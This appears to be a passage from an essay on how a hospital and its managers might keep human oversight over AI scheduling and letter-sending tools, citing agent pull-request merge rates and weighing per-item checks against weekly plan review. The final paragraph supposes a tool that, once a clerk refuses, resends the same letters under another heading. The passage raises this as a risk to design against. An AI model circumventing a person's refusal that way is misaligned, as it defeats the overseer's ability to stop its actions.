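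Developers also don't use all of the work that agents finish. Cursor reports that in June 2026 developers merged 67% of the pull requests that came from its agents' shortest conversations and 59% of those from the longest. The figures don't show why the rest didn't become part of the program.

This suggests having people review the weekly plan instead of each booking. A clerk who spends five seconds checking each of 100 bookings a day probably catches very little. Over a five-day week those checks take about 40 minutes, which is enough time to read one weekly plan properly.

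The hospital could let the tool fill a cancelled slot from a list of patients who have agreed to come at short notice. For this task the tool has few options, the harm from a mistake is small, and a patient who gets the wrong time will phone. A person should still decide whether to take anyone off the waiting list, refuse a referral or sign a contract. Patients who are taken off the list or refused may never phone, because they may not know about the decision.

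The managers should also check that the person can stop the action. If the tool sends 500 letters at nine o'clock and the clerk reads the batch at ten, her approval comes too late. It may also come too late if the department has already cut its staff on the assumption that she will agree. If she says no, the tool shouldn't be able to send the same letters the next morning under another heading.
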